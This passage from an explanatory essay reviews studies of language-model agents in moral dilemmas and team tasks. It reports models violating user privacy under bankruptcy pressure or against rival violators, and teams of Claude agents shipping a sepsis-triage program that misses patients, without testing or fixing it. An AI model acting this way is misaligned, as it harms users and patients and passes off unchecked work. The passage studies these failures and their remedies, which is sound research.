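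The rest of the pattern is harder to explain by stable values. Most models scored highest on contractual reporting and lowest on privacy, although a privacy violation harms outsiders who have no say. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models were kinder to a business partner than to a competitor.

The opponent's behaviour also affected the models' choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the privacy story, Claude respected privacy in every round against a rival that did the same, but in only 25% of rounds against a violator. GPT-4o respected privacy more often against a violator (75% of the time) than against a respectful rival (40%). Claude's behaviour resembles Gauthier's conditional cooperation, but a rival's misconduct doesn't obviously weaken a company's duty to its own users.

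In half the runs, the prompt added that the company would go bankrupt if its profit in any month fell below 20. Eight of the nine models then scored lower on average, while DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same. In the privacy story, respecting privacy risked bankruptcy mainly if the rival violated it in a month with fewer than 80 new users, because a quarter of the market would then bring in less than 20. Yet Claude's score against the rival that never violated privacy fell from 100% to 2%.

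The prompts didn't tell the model to act selfishly, so explicit instructions can't explain the defections. The prompts did cast the model as a chief executive or business partner with money at stake, which may have suggested a selfish aim. Rewording the prompts changed the morality scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only about 2 percentage points on average, so the exact phrasing probably wasn't responsible.

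Newer models have since replaced these. Their defection in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments doesn't show how they would act in MoralSim, because the prompts in those experiments told them to count only points. Tewolde and colleagues cite *GT-HarmBench* (2026) as another test of models in dilemmas with moral stakes.

### Training a model on a utility function

If a developer wants an agent with definite moral preferences, it could try to train them in. Lu and colleagues made one version of GPT-4o from the choices of a purely self-interested agent and another from those of homo moralis with κ = 0.5, which gives equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if the other player used its strategy. Each version learned from 400 examples, produced as follows:

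1. The researchers drew random payoffs for a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. They assumed that the other player would cooperate as often as people had in the earlier experiment: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection.
3. They calculated the strategy with the highest utility for the chosen type of agent.
4. They wrote out the calculation and its answer for the model to imitate.

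Most of the examples were cases where the chosen type would act differently from other types, such as an altruist.

Suppose mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. For a selfish player moving first, the expected payoffs are

Cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

Defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

So it should cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. Homo moralis should also cooperate when moving first, but it should return cooperation when moving second. Two players who did this would get 81 each, while two who cooperated first and defected second would average 62.

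The researchers then tested both versions on the games that people had played:

| Player | Cooperates first | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

All three versions of GPT-4o faced the same test prompts, so the training caused the differences between them. The moral version followed its formula even when the formula favours exploitation. When mutual cooperation paid 45 each, a lone defector 90 and a lone cooperator 10, it reciprocated cooperation only 32% of the time. If both players cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50 each, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation.

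The self-interested version was less consistent. In the same game, the payoff for mutual defection was 15, and the model predicted that the other player would cooperate about half the time, whichever move the model made. Based on its predictions, the expected payoff was 27.5 for cooperating first and about 50 for defecting, yet it always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was the best choice. In a trust game, this version also returned money 55% of the time, although keeping it always gave a higher payoff.

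Outside games of this kind, the training changed behaviour in ways that the two utility functions don't predict. In one set of questions about self-driving cars, the model imagined riding in a car that had to sacrifice its passengers or kill 20 pedestrians. It rated its willingness to buy a car programmed to save the most lives, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | Riding with a co-worker | Riding with a family member |
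|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 71 | 66 |
| Self-interested | 88 | 20 |
| Moral | 67 | 66 |

Lu and colleagues take the large drop as a sign of self-interest and the steady ratings as a sign of Kantian impartiality. But the model was a passenger in both cases, so a purely selfish buyer should have wanted protection in both. The self-interested version instead rated cars that always protect their passengers at about 1 and 0. The moral version's ratings are also close to the original model's.

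Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 1.93. Homo moralis sellers should charge more than selfish ones, because each values what it would earn if both charged its price. With κ = 0.5, the formula gives an equilibrium price of about 1.71 for a single round. But the moral version charged less than the self-interested one, and often slightly less than 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. The formula gives no weight to customers, who benefit from lower prices but aren't players in the game. The training may have strengthened a broader concept of moral behaviour already present in GPT-4o. The pricing results are tentative because there were only three runs for each pairing and prompt.

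### Teams with a common goal

In these dilemmas, a player could gain at another's expense. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) instead studied agents that all worked toward the same goals. It compared a single programmer with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal.

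Agents were told to write a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and programs written by teams usually caught fewer cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task didn't predict its gap on the other.

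Diffusion of responsibility was the main cause of the gap in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it, often because it lay outside their assigned part. Differences in testing the program, discovering the problem and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the average gap in this task, but much less of the gap in the recommender task.

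Selfishness can't explain these results, because the agents had no competing interests and no instructions to favour themselves. The results are closer to Regan's example of Whiff and Poof, who can each act rightly while together missing the best outcome. Agents that reasoned as a team would have worked out the best plan for the whole group, including who should check the final product. However, a lower safety score also meant a lower cost, so the teams were making a different trade-off rather than simply writing worse programs.

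Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did group chats or having agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who had the authority to change any part of the program. In a set of consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 also produced less ethical proposals when working as a team. This happened with both neutral and business-first prompts, so the business instructions don't fully explain that result either.

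Similar agents can also fail to divide work between them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services. A group could complete at most eight requests. If the agents chose independently, all using the same optimal probability, they would complete 7.40 on average. With five different models, groups left capacity unused after seeing a shared record of earlier successes.

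Adding a number to each agent's prompt helped when the nine agents in a group received different numbers. In two of the models, groups whose members all saw the same number did markedly worse. Individual agents chose each service about equally often in both arrangements, so the loss came from agents making the same choice at the same time. This fits the earlier point that copies need independent sources of randomness when they have to act differently.

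*Worse Together* (2026) covers agents that serve different users, as the haulage agents do. In four simulated environments, giving each user a separate agent often led to worse results than having one agent coordinate for everyone, though the size and direction of the difference varied with the model and setting. Since the agents represented different people, they could face conflicts like those of Parfit's two parents. But the causes also included agents that gradually stopped taking part, unfinished work, and requests that never reached or influenced the right agent, none of which appear in a payoff table. A team lead or extra guidance could restore performance in the simulations, but agents that work for separate companies may have nobody with the authority to lead them.
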